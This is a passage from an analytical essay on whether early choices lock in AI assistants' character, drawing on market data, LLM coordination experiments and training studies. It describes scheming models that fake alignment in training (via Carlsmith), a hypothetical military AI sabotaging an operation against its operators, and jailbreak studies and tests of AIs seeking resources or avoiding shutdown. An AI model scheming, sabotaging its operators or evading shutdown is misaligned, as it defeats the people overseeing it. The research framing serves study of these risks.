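Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected in 2025 that these conventions might not have emerged from interaction. Language models' training data includes descriptions of coordination games and the results of experiments on them. When they showed a model the instructions and asked about them, it identified a coordination game, gave repeating a successful choice as the strategy, and predicted rapid convergence. They also argued that agents that keep using a name after it succeeds will agree almost automatically.

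In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) point out that different pairs succeed with different names at first. If every agent stuck with its first success, the population would stay divided, so the strategy the model described can't explain why everyone ends up agreeing. When they asked the models how many opponents they had, the models always said one, whereas published naming games usually involve whole populations. They add that an agent following a remembered script would have no reason to give up an established name when a minority kept using another.

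The reply is most convincing about which name wins, because knowing how coordination games end gives a model no reason to prefer M to Q, and different models favour different names. Reading about such games may still have made the agents more inclined to coordinate at all, and that is harder to rule out. Bin Tareaf asked models separately whether they recognised the experiments, and their answers didn't predict how they behaved, which is some evidence against the objection.

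Even if the conventions emerge from interaction, the agents in each population are copies of a single model and share its tendencies. Members of a human group vary more, so the result may depend more on who happens to meet first.

### Outcomes that are arbitrary but repeatable

In the benchmark's standard version of the naming game, every agent saw the same ten names in the same order. Six models reached a convention after 50 interactions, the earliest the test could detect one. Bin Tareaf had kept detailed records for five of them, and in all five the agents matched in each of the first twenty interactions, always on the first name in the list.

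Bin Tareaf at first concluded that the agents were not negotiating. He then gave each agent its own shuffled list to check whether they were just choosing whatever came first. The same five models still settled on the same name as before, but took between 75 and 129 interactions. So the agents shared a preference for the name itself, and the common list order had helped them agree on it immediately. In one other model, shuffling the lists changed the winning name from A to E.

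In the terms introduced at the start, these conventions are arbitrary but not accidental. The winning name was no better than the other nine, but it would almost certainly have won again if the game had been rerun with different random pairings. Unlike the rule of the road on Arthur's island, the result depends on preferences the models had before the game began, so only a different model, or sometimes a different set-up, would change it.

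Cooperation can be just as repeatable and as easy to change. The benchmark included a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The model Qwen3-8B cooperated in every round of all 30 runs, but its cooperation rate fell by 99 percentage points when the instructions also asked it to reason step by step before answering. Qwen3-14B cooperated in 85 percent of rounds, and listing the same two actions in the opposite order lowered that rate by 58 points. These models are far weaker than the leading ones, which may be steadier. Still, a developer who saw only the 30 identical results could not have known that Qwen3-8B's cooperation depended on the wording of the prompt.

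Reruns are a limited test of path dependence because they vary only the chance events. They can show which outcomes depend on luck, but not which depend on an early design choice, since every rerun includes that choice. If companies' models have similar preferences, a disposition could appear in almost every rerun of the industry's history even if competition would have favoured another one had the starting design been different.

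Passaro and colleagues provide the clearest example, because they ran most of their simulations 1,000 times. The agents chose between pairs of words such as "tall" and "short". In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. In one of them, when any agent could meet any other, "she" beat "he" in 95 percent of runs with 1,000 agents and in every run with larger populations. When each agent had only four fixed partners, "he" won 71 percent of runs with 1,000 agents, 95 percent with 10,000 and all of them with 100,000. In a large enough population, someone who reran either version would see the same winner every time and could easily conclude that no other outcome was possible.

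## Whether competition will decide the character of AI systems

The language models in these experiments had fixed preferences and no customers. AI companies can change their models, and they lose money if customers dislike the result, so competition might determine the character of AI systems regardless of companies' early choices. MacAskill and Davidson, who believe that early choices matter a great deal, call this the core argument against their view and reply to it.

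### Why early choices might wash out

The commercial, public and military pressures on AI companies may leave only a narrow range of characters. Users may switch from an assistant that refuses requests to one that doesn't, and an army has little use for a system that might refuse an order. The surviving assistants could be extremely helpful and perhaps also sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. Alternatively, companies may let users customise their assistants, and many characters would then survive in whatever proportions users want. Someone could make either forecast from payoffs and tastes alone, without knowing which character came first.

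Human instructions limit the effect of whatever character remains. When anyone can check the answer to a task, an assistant's character can affect little except whether it gives the answer. A user set on doing something unethical can ignore the assistant's objections or split the task into innocent-looking parts. Many users can also rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation) or fine-tune the model by training it further on their own examples.

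MacAskill and Davidson give the example of an AI company deciding how to divide its computing power between safety research and making its models more capable. An AI adviser might nudge that decision, but managers would still make it, and market forces and the managers' own priorities would influence it far more. This could remain true even when people can check only a tiny fraction of what AI systems do, since chief executives already run large companies while checking only a tiny fraction of the work.

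### Where competition leaves room

Competition may not fully determine the character of AI systems. Companies with very different cultures often succeed in the same industry, and MacAskill and Davidson point out that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok already differ in meaningful ways. They expect the constraints to loosen as AI gets more powerful, because there will probably be only a handful of leading companies, which may copy one another, and at the crucial time there may be just one. Instructions also don't fully specify how an AI should behave, since people often don't know exactly what they want. Someone who asks an assistant how to vote, for example, may not even have a firm view on how to think about the question, and would accept many kinds of answer.

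This shows that companies have a choice, but not that the choice will last. If two characters are equally profitable, a company can replace one with the other next year and lose nothing, just as adopters in Arthur's model follow their own tastes when r and s are zero. The point about speed is stronger. If AI progress becomes very fast, the market may not have time to eliminate choices that reduce a company's profits only slightly. Early choices could then matter even without lock-in, because they would affect decisions made before the market reached equilibrium.

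MacAskill and Davidson also argue that small design changes could bring large benefits at almost no commercial cost, especially in rare situations. Constitutional crises, for example, are too rare for the market to shape how an AI behaves in one. The market also has little influence on behaviour that users hardly mind. Some people may find it mildly annoying when an assistant encourages them to reflect on their values, but not enough to change assistants.

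The weakness of this reply is that a single rare event can suddenly bring strong selection. In one of MacAskill and Davidson's own scenarios, a model with an exemplary character, which the military uses widely, decides that an operation is unjust and sabotages it. The president accuses the company of building an ideological weapon, and a competitor's model that simply follows instructions replaces it. They also expect governments to make demands as soon as AI is powerful enough to threaten them. The American government won't want an AI that would ever try to overthrow it, and China's leaders won't want foreign armies using one that would help overthrow the Communist Party. So politics may shape how an AI behaves in a crisis even if the market doesn't. MacAskill and Davidson conclude that companies should work out acceptable rules with powerful groups in advance, which makes sense if companies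 are only temporarily free to choose their AIs' character.

Companies may also find it hard to shape a model's behaviour in rare situations separately from its everyday behaviour. If customers reward compliance in ordinary work, and training for compliance affects how a model acts in unfamiliar situations, the market will influence what the model does in a constitutional crisis, even if nobody intended that.

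### What the public comes to expect

Unlike those two replies, the argument about public expectations requires history to have a lasting effect. The public has no firm view yet of how an AI should behave, and the first assistants people use may lead them to expect either an AI with ethical commitments or one that simply does what the user wants.

Suppose a landlord asks an assistant for a letter that will frighten a tenant into leaving, without quite breaking the law. If the public expects assistants to have ethical commitments, a company whose assistant writes the letter will be criticized, but if the public expects them to be instruments, the criticism will go to a company whose assistant refuses. Either expectation could then sustain itself, because companies are criticized for departing from it. MacAskill and Davidson suggest that attitudes to fine-tuning could work the same way. In one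 equilibrium, critics attack any leading company that lets customers train away its model's ethical limits, and in another hardly anybody objects.

They describe these equilibria as plausible and don't claim to have measured anything. To show that opinion is malleable, they cite the large changes in attitudes to nuclear power, the insecticide DDT and facial recognition. But those examples also count against lock-in, because if people could change their minds about DDT after years of using it, they could change their minds about obedient assistants. An early choice will last only if opinion is easy to change now and becomes harder to change later.

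Law is one way public opinion could become fixed, and MacAskill and Davidson think regulation is even more clearly path dependent than opinion. Legislators who write rules for AI will probably start from the assistants they know, as Parliament did when it put Stephenson's gauge into railway acts. Companies would then have to keep the disposition even if their customers no longer wanted it. Because legislatures act separately, countries could also settle on different characters, as regions did with railway gauges. But a law lasts only as long as its political support, so regulation would slow a change in public opinion more reliably than it would prevent one.

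### The lock-in argument, premise by premise

Anyone who concludes that an early disposition will survive competition has to accept four premises:

1. More than one disposition can sustain itself once it is common.
2. A disposition becomes more valuable as it becomes more common.
3. This feedback outweighs the selective advantage of any rival disposition.
4. Switching to another disposition is costly, for developers as well as for users.

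A critic could argue that no more than one disposition can sustain itself, because one of the public's two possible expectations would not last. People who regard AI as an instrument might change their minds the first time an assistant helped somebody commit a massacre, and people who expect AI to have ethical commitments might tire of its refusals.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026), a survey of AI users conducted in late 2025, mainly through technology forums, provides a little evidence about refusals. Of 170 answers about what frustrated users most, 26 concerned censorship, which included needless refusals, and only 5 concerned sycophancy. If other users feel the same, everyday use pushes companies toward compliance, as the wash-out argument predicts. But most of the ChatGPT users in the survey had started with ChatGPT, so their complaints can't show what users would have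 objected to if they had first become used to a different assistant.

The claim that a design becomes more valuable as more people use it is harder to defend for AI dispositions than for typewriter keyboards. A typist needed a keyboard that other offices used, but an honest assistant is just as useful to each user whether it has one or a million. Any feedback that locks in a disposition therefore has to come from another source, such as public expectations, regulation, or the influence of existing models on the training of later ones.

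Feedback can also be negative. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises forecasts in which AI gradually takes over human roles, because they include only feedback that speeds up the trend. People also organise against a technology as it spreads. If obedient assistants became universal, they would help with more frauds, and each fraud might persuade more people to demand ethical limits. The feedback strength k would then be negative, and the market would tend toward a mixture, as it does under diminishing returns.

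Some of what people call lock-in doesn't involve this kind of feedback. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) uses the term for a state in which many people rely on AI without checking it enough, and shared standards of knowledge decline as a result. Hila models this as a prisoner's dilemma. If people play that game only once, the bad outcome doesn't depend on earlier events, so it resembles overfishing more than the convention of driving on one side of the road. Hila recommends social norms and institutional rules, which work by changing the payoffs.

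Nobody has measured g or k for the dispositions of AI systems, so the threshold from the earlier model can only illustrate how the two forces interact. Let A be a principled assistant and B an obedient one, with g = 1 and k = 4 as before. A keeps its users as long as its share stays above 62.5 percent. In the earlier model, A's lead ended only if many people switched together. But a few companies supply most AI assistants. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, found that 58 percent of American users had ChatGPT as their main assistant in June 2026, and 25 percent had Gemini.

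Suppose that every assistant is principled and one company makes its own obedient.

| Company's share of users | Payoff from A afterwards | Payoff from B afterwards | Who has a reason to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 3.00 | 2.00 | The company's own users |
| 58 percent | 1.68 | 3.32 | Everybody else |

The smaller company would lose users by changing, but if the larger one changed, the rest of the market would follow. One company's decision can therefore end a lock-in that a hundred independent people would maintain for longer than the age of the universe. The larger company couldn't reverse the change by itself. If every assistant were obedient and the company made its own principled, A's share would be 58 percent, still below the threshold. With g at 0.1, the threshold falls to about 51 percent and the company could lead the market in either direction. With g above 4, obedient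 assistants win from any starting point.

The best objection to the premise that feedback outweighs selection is that g could be very large in the markets that matter most. An assistant that refuses all military work loses the whole military market, even though one that refuses only one request in ten thousand loses almost no business. But MacAskill and Davidson note that the public hardly cares what an AI believes about the foundations of ethics. The premise might therefore hold for only some of an assistant's dispositions, much as history mattered for citrate use in Lenski's bacteria but not for growth on glucose.

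### How easily developers and customers switch

Technical standards are a poor guide to how hard it is to replace an AI model. The railways of the American South had to move thousands of miles of rail to change their gauge, whereas an AI company can release a newly trained model to all its customers on the same day. According to *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, OpenAI automatically moves its business and university customers to its newest models and lets them keep some older ones only for a limited period. OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT in August 2025 and retired the model's two main versions from the service six months later (OpenAI, 2026).

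A new model needn't have a new character, though. Railways replaced their wheels many times without changing the gauge. MacAskill and Davidson expect company employees to resist departing from what they have done before. In a comment on the forum version of their essay, Michael Dickens objects that today's methods of shaping character won't work on AI that is far more capable than people, so choices made now won't matter in the end. Davidson replies that developers could use new methods to aim for the same character.

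Developers also can't recall a model after publishing its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, because anyone can keep running a copy. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) examined requests for such models and found that older versions remained in heavy use. DeepSeek-V3/R1 received the most requests, ahead of the newer DeepSeek-V3.2.

Business customers can change models quickly. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use many companies' models. In January 2026, closed models (those whose weights aren't public) from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 62 percent of its traffic. By July they handled 23 percent, although their own traffic had almost tripled. A growing population protects an early convention only if newcomers follow it,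 and Taboga's figures imply that about 83 percent of the growth in those six months went to other models. OpenRouter is designed to make switching easy, so customers elsewhere probably switch more slowly.

Customers are more settled than this turnover suggests. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that the leading models changed often, but most firms concentrated their use on one model. Over time, more firms used several models, which the researchers interpret as experimentation. Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs* that use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on OpenRouter fell when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Use of competing models showed no obvious change, so customers seem to have moved to the same developer's newer model.

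Consumers try more assistants than they rely on. Four in five of the 1,999 people in Zou's survey had tried a second assistant, but only about 43 percent used different ones for different tasks. In a survey by Awan and colleagues, 82 percent had used at least two in the previous six months. Awan and colleagues call switching costs negligible, but one of their results suggests that habit has a strong effect. People whose first assistant was ChatGPT rated their satisfaction with it at 4.16 out of 5, while those who came to it from another assistant gave it 2.82. Habit isn't the only possible explanation, since people who started with another assistant may have had different tastes all along.

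Some of these researchers have ties to the industry. Zou works for Profound, a marketing software company. Fradkin was at Boston University and MIT when he wrote *Demand for LLMs*. By November 2025, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025) listed him as a principal economist at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and OpenAI. Some of the data he and Demirer used came from Microsoft, another investor in OpenAI. Awan and his colleagues are independent researchers, and Taboga works for Italy's central bank. The results of all these researchers agree well enough that industry ties probably don't explain their overall findings.

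All these studies measure loyalty to a company or a model, not to a disposition. Taboga lists several obstacles to switching, including losing past conversations and having to connect a new assistant to a firm's other software. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that leaving also gets harder as an assistant accumulates personal memories of its user, though less so if users have the right to take those memories with them. These obstacles tie people to a company, so they make it easier for the company to change its assistant's character without losing customers. Only one item on Taboga's list clearly discourages changes to the behaviour itself. Firms tune prompts and tests to how a particular model behaves, and would have to revise them after any change of character.

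### The return and withdrawal of GPT-4o

The strongest test so far of whether users can hold a developer to an existing character came on 7 August 2025, when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts on X that used the hashtag #Keep4o in the days that followed. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 percent described depending on it for work or other practical purposes. One user, who called the assistant Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." The posts are evidence that some users felt strongly, but they came from only 381 accounts and can't show how common the feeling was.

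OpenAI gave in within days and brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying customers. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* puts the reversal within 24 hours, while Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* dates chief executive Sam Altman's promise to Sunday, 10 August. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that users were protesting again, but this time the company retired it anyway. Software developers could still use the model through OpenAI's programming interface.

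The figure of 0.1 percent understates the attachment, since people had to pay for GPT-4o and select it themselves. It also represents hundreds of thousands of the service's hundreds of millions of users. Their protest delayed the change by six months but didn't stop it. Very few of the posts in Lai's sample mentioned moving to another company's assistant. Lai suggests that people who saw the companion as inseparable from OpenAI's service had nowhere else to take it, so they could only complain. That left them with less power than a typist in the 1890s, who could refuse to learn a new keyboard and go to an employer that had the old one.

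Some of the anger was about how OpenAI made the change. Of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52 percent contained appeals to users' rights, compared with about 15 percent of the other posts. The sample is small, but it suggests that developers can make switching easier for users by giving notice and offering a choice.

Some of GPT-4o's warmth outlasted the model. OpenAI says that the protest directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users can now pick a tone such as "Friendly" and adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT is. This outcome would be path dependence if people wanted warmth because GPT-4o had got them used to it, and an equilibrium if people like warm assistants anyway and any company would have found that out. Records of the people who protested can't show which explanation is right, for the reason Gelastopoulos and colleagues give. A better test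 would let people who had never used GPT-4o choose between warmer and cooler assistants. If they also preferred the warmer ones, that would support the wash-out argument, including its less welcome prediction, since critics had called a version of GPT-4o sycophantic.

### Different characters side by side

The market may also settle on several characters at once. Zou found that Claude was the main assistant of only 7 percent of users but handled a third of coding tasks, while Microsoft Copilot's share of work tasks was roughly twice its share of personal tasks. These differences need not reflect character, since Claude may be better at code, and employers or schools provide most of Copilot's paid plans. Grok is the clearest case of a disposition with its own customers. Its users told Awan and colleagues that its content policy was their most important reason for choosing it, though only 26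 answered. Taboga expects models with similar abilities to remain imperfect substitutes, partly because people want different amounts of initiative, caution and explanation.

AI assistants with different characters can coexist more easily than different railway gauges can, because using one does less to prevent the use of another. One person can use an obedient assistant for spreadsheets and a principled one for advice, and a company can sell both characters from the same model. MacAskill and Davidson point out that other businesses may build many products on a few models, but the developers of those models will decide how much the products' characters can vary.

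Early choices could then persist in default settings and limits on customisation, even if no single character took over. Defaults may affect most people. Zou found that roughly 60 percent of users didn't know whether their assistant's developer trained models on their conversations. If users know as little about character settings, a company that offers twenty personalities could still determine, through its default, how nearly everyone's assistant behaves.

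For some dispositions, the coexistence of different assistants has almost the same effect as convergence on the most obedient one. Somebody who wants help with a biological weapon will look for the assistant least likely to refuse, so a principled assistant protects other people only if every other assistant capable of helping also refuses. Bluntness is different, because a user can choose a blunt assistant without affecting anyone who prefers a gentle one.

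## Whether a model's dispositions are fixed early in its training

Even if customers would accept an assistant with a different character, the developer still has to be able to train one. How hard that is may depend on whether later training can override dispositions formed early on.

AI safety researchers call training path dependent to the extent that the final model's behaviour depends on the details and order of its training. They are most interested in behaviour in unfamiliar situations, because two models can give the same outputs on every training example and still behave differently elsewhere. A training run's random seed is the number that sets its random elements, chiefly the starting weights and the order of the text.

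| | If path dependence is high | If path dependence is low |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a run with a new seed | The models differ in unfamiliar situations | The models behave much alike |
| Two developers with similar methods | Small differences in procedure can produce different dispositions | Both end up with similar dispositions |
| Testing a half-trained model | The results are a good guide to the finished model | Later training may overturn them |
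| Intervening early | The effect can last | The effect fades unless later training maintains it |

High path dependence makes early intervention more worthwhile for a developer, but it also means that a method that worked in one training run may fail in the next.

### Why early learning might last

A network learns through many small changes to its weights, each of which reduces its errors on the current examples. Once it has learned one way to get the right answers, few errors remain, so there is little pressure to learn another. Suppose a model is learning which requests to refuse, and the harmful ones in its examples nearly always contain alarming words such as "kill". It could learn to react to the words or to the harm. If it learns to react to the words first, it already gets the examples right, and training does little to teach it about harm. The finished model may then refuse a harmless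 request, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, because it contains the word "kill".

A network may also have several stable ways of representing the same task. Some features work well only in combination, like the colours in Page's four-colour urn that support each other. A small change to one combination makes performance worse, and further training reverses the change. Only a large change would move the network to a different combination.

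Other facts about training favour the low case. Networks sometimes memorise their examples and then, much later, switch suddenly to a general method. This switch could wipe out whatever the model had learned first. Networks also have so many weights that there may nearly always be a route from one solution to another along which performance never gets worse.

In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, Carlsmith considers what would happen if training could gradually turn one kind of model into another. A schemer, a model that behaves well in training in order to gain power later, might have simpler goals than a model that just seeks reward on its current task, but it would be slower because it would have to do extra reasoning. If training favours speed strongly enough, it might produce a schemer first and then gradually turn it into a reward-seeker.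 If training favours simplicity, it could instead turn a reward-seeker into a schemer. In both cases, enough training would produce the favoured kind of model, whichever came first.

Carlsmith raises this as a possibility, then sets it aside to examine arguments in which order does matter. He notes that people who worry about scheming usually assume that a schemer would arise early and then lock itself in. The lock-in would happen because training puts little pressure on a schemer's goals once it scores well. As with stochastically stable outcomes, a lot depends on how long "enough" training is. If the favoured result takes a thousand times longer than developers are willing to train, we can't use it to predict what their released models will be like.

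### When a model acquires its values

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked the opinions of four language models through post-training. They started with pretrained versions of Llama 3, with 3 and 8 billion weights, and Qwen 3, with 4 and 8 billion. Their test has 50 questions on each of 11 topics, and each question calls for a judgement, such as whether a country should stop immigration. At regular points in training, they collected five answers to each question. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 and agreed with GPT-4o 92 percent of the time. The researchers defined a model's value on a topic as the average of these probabilities over the topic's questions.

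Supervised fine-tuning changed these values quickly, and the direction depended on the examples. In WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, 72 percent of the relevant examples were neutral. Training on it made the smallest Llama model 38 percentage points more neutral on immigration, and this shift had essentially peaked after 9 percent of the training steps. In Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, 67 percent of the relevant examples were supportive. Training on it made the same model 15 points more supportive and only 1 point more neutral. People use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them opinions.

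Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference optimization, using two popular datasets and three algorithms (PPO, DPO and SimPO). They conclude that this stage caused little or no change, which is a little too strong for some of their figures. On abortion, immigration and climate change, most of the shifts they list are 13 points or less, but support on climate change rose by 20 points with PPO and 27 with SimPO. Both increases are larger than the 15-point effect of Alpaca on immigration.

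The usual lack of change seems to come from the data. In popular preference datasets, the better-rated and worse-rated answers mostly express the same opinion and differ in length, tone or style. Bhatia and colleagues provided a stronger signal by generating a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They trained models to prefer the supporting answers in one condition and the opposing answers in the other.

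When the preferred answers were supportive, DPO raised the smallest Llama model's support on immigration by 53 points, more than supervised fine-tuning had changed any of its immigration scores reported above. SimPO raised it by 15 points. These shifts show that supervised fine-tuning had not made the model's values irreversible. The values usually survive preference optimization because the preference data contain little that opposes them.

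PPO left the values almost unchanged even with the stronger data. But PPO includes a penalty for departing from the fine-tuned model, and the values changed more when the researchers reduced it. The penalty works like a switching cost that the developer sets. DPO provides better evidence that the starting point matters. When the preferred answers opposed immigration, a position the fine-tuned model rarely took, DPO shifted the model only part of the way toward that position in the amount of training the researchers gave it.

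Josh Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a similar pattern for safety in much larger models, in *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026). They took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, applied only supervised fine-tuning, and compared the resulting models with the ones Google had released. They tested the models on ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and a programming task that a model could cheat on. They also examined responses to 50,000 anonymised user prompts. The two versions of each model behaved very similarly, which surprised the researchers. They caution that this may not hold for other companies' models or for later versions of Gemini.

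Like the results with ordinary preference data, this suggests that later training did not change the models' dispositions much, but it does not show whether later training could have. Knowing which stage produces a trait also does not make the trait easy to remove. In a later post, the same Google DeepMind team reports that deleting fine-tuning examples that show an undesirable trait often works surprisingly poorly.

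### Training the same model again

Repeating a pretraining run is the closest AI equivalent to Lenski's twelve flasks of bacteria. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used repeated runs to study refusals. They started with 75 models of 1 billion weights each, which another group had pretrained on 25 collections of text, using three seeds for each. They gave every model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, producing 150 models. They then sampled 20 responses from each model to each of 3,212 harmful requests worded to get past its safeguards, and measured how often the model failed to refuse.

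| What two models have in common | Average correlation between their failures |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining text but different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the text nor the run | 0.779 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that two models had the same pattern of weaknesses. A new pretraining run on the same text reduced the correlation by 0.173, and changing the text as well reduced it by only another 0.032. Pretraining on the same text therefore did little to give two models the same weaknesses. The researchers could use the pattern to match models from the same pretraining run in all 75 cases. When they judged a sample of the answers themselves, models from the same run were again more alike than models from different runs.

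Chang and colleagues also pretrained one model twice more from its original seed, with the same starting weights and order of text. The three models resembled one another only slightly more than models with different seeds did, with an average correlation of 0.844 compared with 0.814. Computer chips don't always carry out the same calculation in the same way, and training seems to magnify the tiny differences that result. This fits Page's account of early path dependence, in which identical starts lead to different outcomes because of chance events along the way.

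A model's overall failure rate was more predictable. By rough estimates, the choice of text accounted for 49 percent of the variation in this rate, the pretraining run for 32 percent and the order of the safety training for 19 percent. A developer can therefore influence how safe a model is on average without knowing which requests will get past it. The evidence favours the high case more clearly for particular weaknesses than for the general tendency to refuse.

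Seeds make little difference to overall ability. Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared 50 pretraining runs of small models and found that training generally followed the same course, with some outliers. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a model with 3 billion weights averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on standard tests. These results favour the low case. The contrast probably arises because training pushes every run toward accurate prediction but leaves open how a model should handle a disguised request unlike any in its examples.

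Larger models might also vary less. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of models with different seeds become more similar early in training, then diverge, and then slowly converge again. Larger models reconverged faster, and smaller ones never did. But the study measured predictions about text, not refusals. Chang and colleagues found gaps of 0.204, 0.211 and 0.171 in models with 150 million, 300 million and 1 billion weights, which isn't a clear decline. Repeating the test on much larger models would be expensive, since even a model with 7 billion weights can take about 15,000 hours of chip time per run.

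### What models read about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether text about AI in pretraining affects how a model later behaves. They compared four models with 6.9 billion weights each. One learned from ordinary text, and another from text with most of the discussion of AI removed. A third learned from ordinary text with about 1 percent synthetic documents added, which showed AI systems behaving well, and the fourth from a similar mix in which the synthetic documents showed them behaving badly. The researchers then asked each model to choose between two actions, where the worse one would, for example, help an AI gain resources or avoid being shut down.

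Before post-training, the model trained on ordinary text chose the worse action 45 percent of the time. Removing discussion of AI from the training text lowered this to 31 percent. Adding examples of bad behaviour raised it to 51 percent, and adding examples of good behaviour lowered it to 9 percent. All four models then received identical post-training. When they were also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the worse action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained with examples of good behaviour.

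The effect of the good examples survived post-training, as the high case predicts. The bad effect of the bad examples did not, since after post-training the model pretrained on them behaved better than the one pretrained only on ordinary text. The safety examples in post-training dealt mostly with people misusing AI, while the test was about deception and the pursuit of power. Pretraining may have kept its influence partly because later training did so little to target these dispositions. The researchers could afford only one run of each version, so chance might explain the smaller differences, though probably not a gap of 25 points.

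The good examples were effective even when they came late in pretraining, and the content of the data mattered much more than its timing. After post-training, a model trained on them only in the last 1 percent of its pretraining chose badly 15.2 percent of the time, against 13.2 percent for the model trained on them throughout.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found that timing had a larger effect. They added short first-person reflections to about 10 percent of the documents, each commenting on the text in light of a written set of values. They trained one model on the reflections throughout pretraining and another on them only in the final stage. Both models learned from the same text in total and received the same post-training.

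On dilemmas unlike anything in the training examples, the model trained on the reflections throughout chose the risky action 19 percentage points less often than the model trained on them only at the end. It prioritised truthfulness and justice most, while the other model still favoured learning and creativity, as did models never trained on the reflections. In a smaller pair of models, the gap in risky choices was only about 4 points, so timing may matter more as training grows. For refusing harmful requests, training on the reflections only at the end worked at least as well.

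This is evidence that order can matter even when the totals are the same, which is the distinction Page drew with his urns. But no model was trained on the reflections only at the beginning, so their advantage may come from appearing alongside many kinds of text rather than from coming first. The improvement on the dilemmas also depended on fine-tuning with answers written in the same voice as the reflections, so a developer could lose much of it by fine-tuning on different examples later.

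Starting safety measures later in pretraining sometimes produces a safer model. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, introduced them at the start of pretraining, after 20 percent of it, or after 60 percent. In ordinary use, the models that began after 20 or 60 percent were often the safest, but when the researchers also steered the model away from text it was likely to mark as harmful, starting immediately worked best. Models that started later were also trained on fewer safety documents, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of timing from that of quantity.

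### Whether models revert to their pretrained behaviour

If pretraining has a lasting effect, a fine-tuned model might return to its earlier behaviour when trained on something else. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this elasticity and compare it to a spring. They treat a model as a way of compressing all its training data. In their theory, a small amount of new training changes how well the model fits each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data are 1,000 times larger than the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data changes 1,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data.

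Their experiments agreed with the general prediction. Under further fine-tuning, the models' performance fell quickly at first and then much more slowly once they were close to their pretrained behaviour. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that models trained on more good examples started out better but deteriorated faster when Ji and colleagues fine-tuned them on bad ones.

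In the theory, the earliest stage has the most influence because it uses the most data, so the result supports the high case less strongly than it first appears to. The theorem is about a model trained on all the datasets combined, regardless of their order. If post-training used as much data as pretraining, the same reasoning would give pretraining no special advantage. Minder and colleagues note that some developers already use about as much computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, as for pretraining.

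Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, show that reversal can go in either direction. Let S be the chance that a model gives an aligned answer, meaning one that meets the developer's standard. In the simplest version of their model, a small amount of further training changes S in proportion to

S(1 − S) × (R + D), where R = (1 − S)·c₋ − S·c₊

D is the pull of the new examples and R is the rebound. c₊ and c₋ measure how narrow the model's ranges of aligned and misaligned answers are, respectively, from near 0 when the answers vary widely to 1 when they are always the same. Suppose both are 0.5. If S is 0.9, R is −0.4 and pulls the model away from alignment. If S is 0.1, R is +0.4 and pulls it back toward alignment. R acts together with D, so if the new examples exactly matched the model's own answers, the two would cancel and nothing would change.

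A model trained to misbehave can therefore rebound just as strongly as one trained to behave well, so a rebound isn't evidence on its own that pretraining has an especially lasting effect. But earlier training can still affect how a model responds to later training. Huang and colleagues trained models to behave safely, weakened that behaviour with other training, and then repeated the safety training. The models relearned the behaviour faster than they had first learned it, and the same happened in experiments on the emotional tone of a model's answers. Two models that behave alike may therefore differ in how easily a developer can change them, and tests of their current behaviour wouldn't reveal the difference.

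## Whether dispositions pass from one generation of models to the next

When a developer pretrains a new model from random weights, it doesn't inherit the old model's weights, but the old model's dispositions can still pass to the new one in other ways. The web contains text written by earlier assistants, developers train new models on old models' answers, AI systems help build their successors, and users who have picked up an assistant's views may supply the data for the next one.

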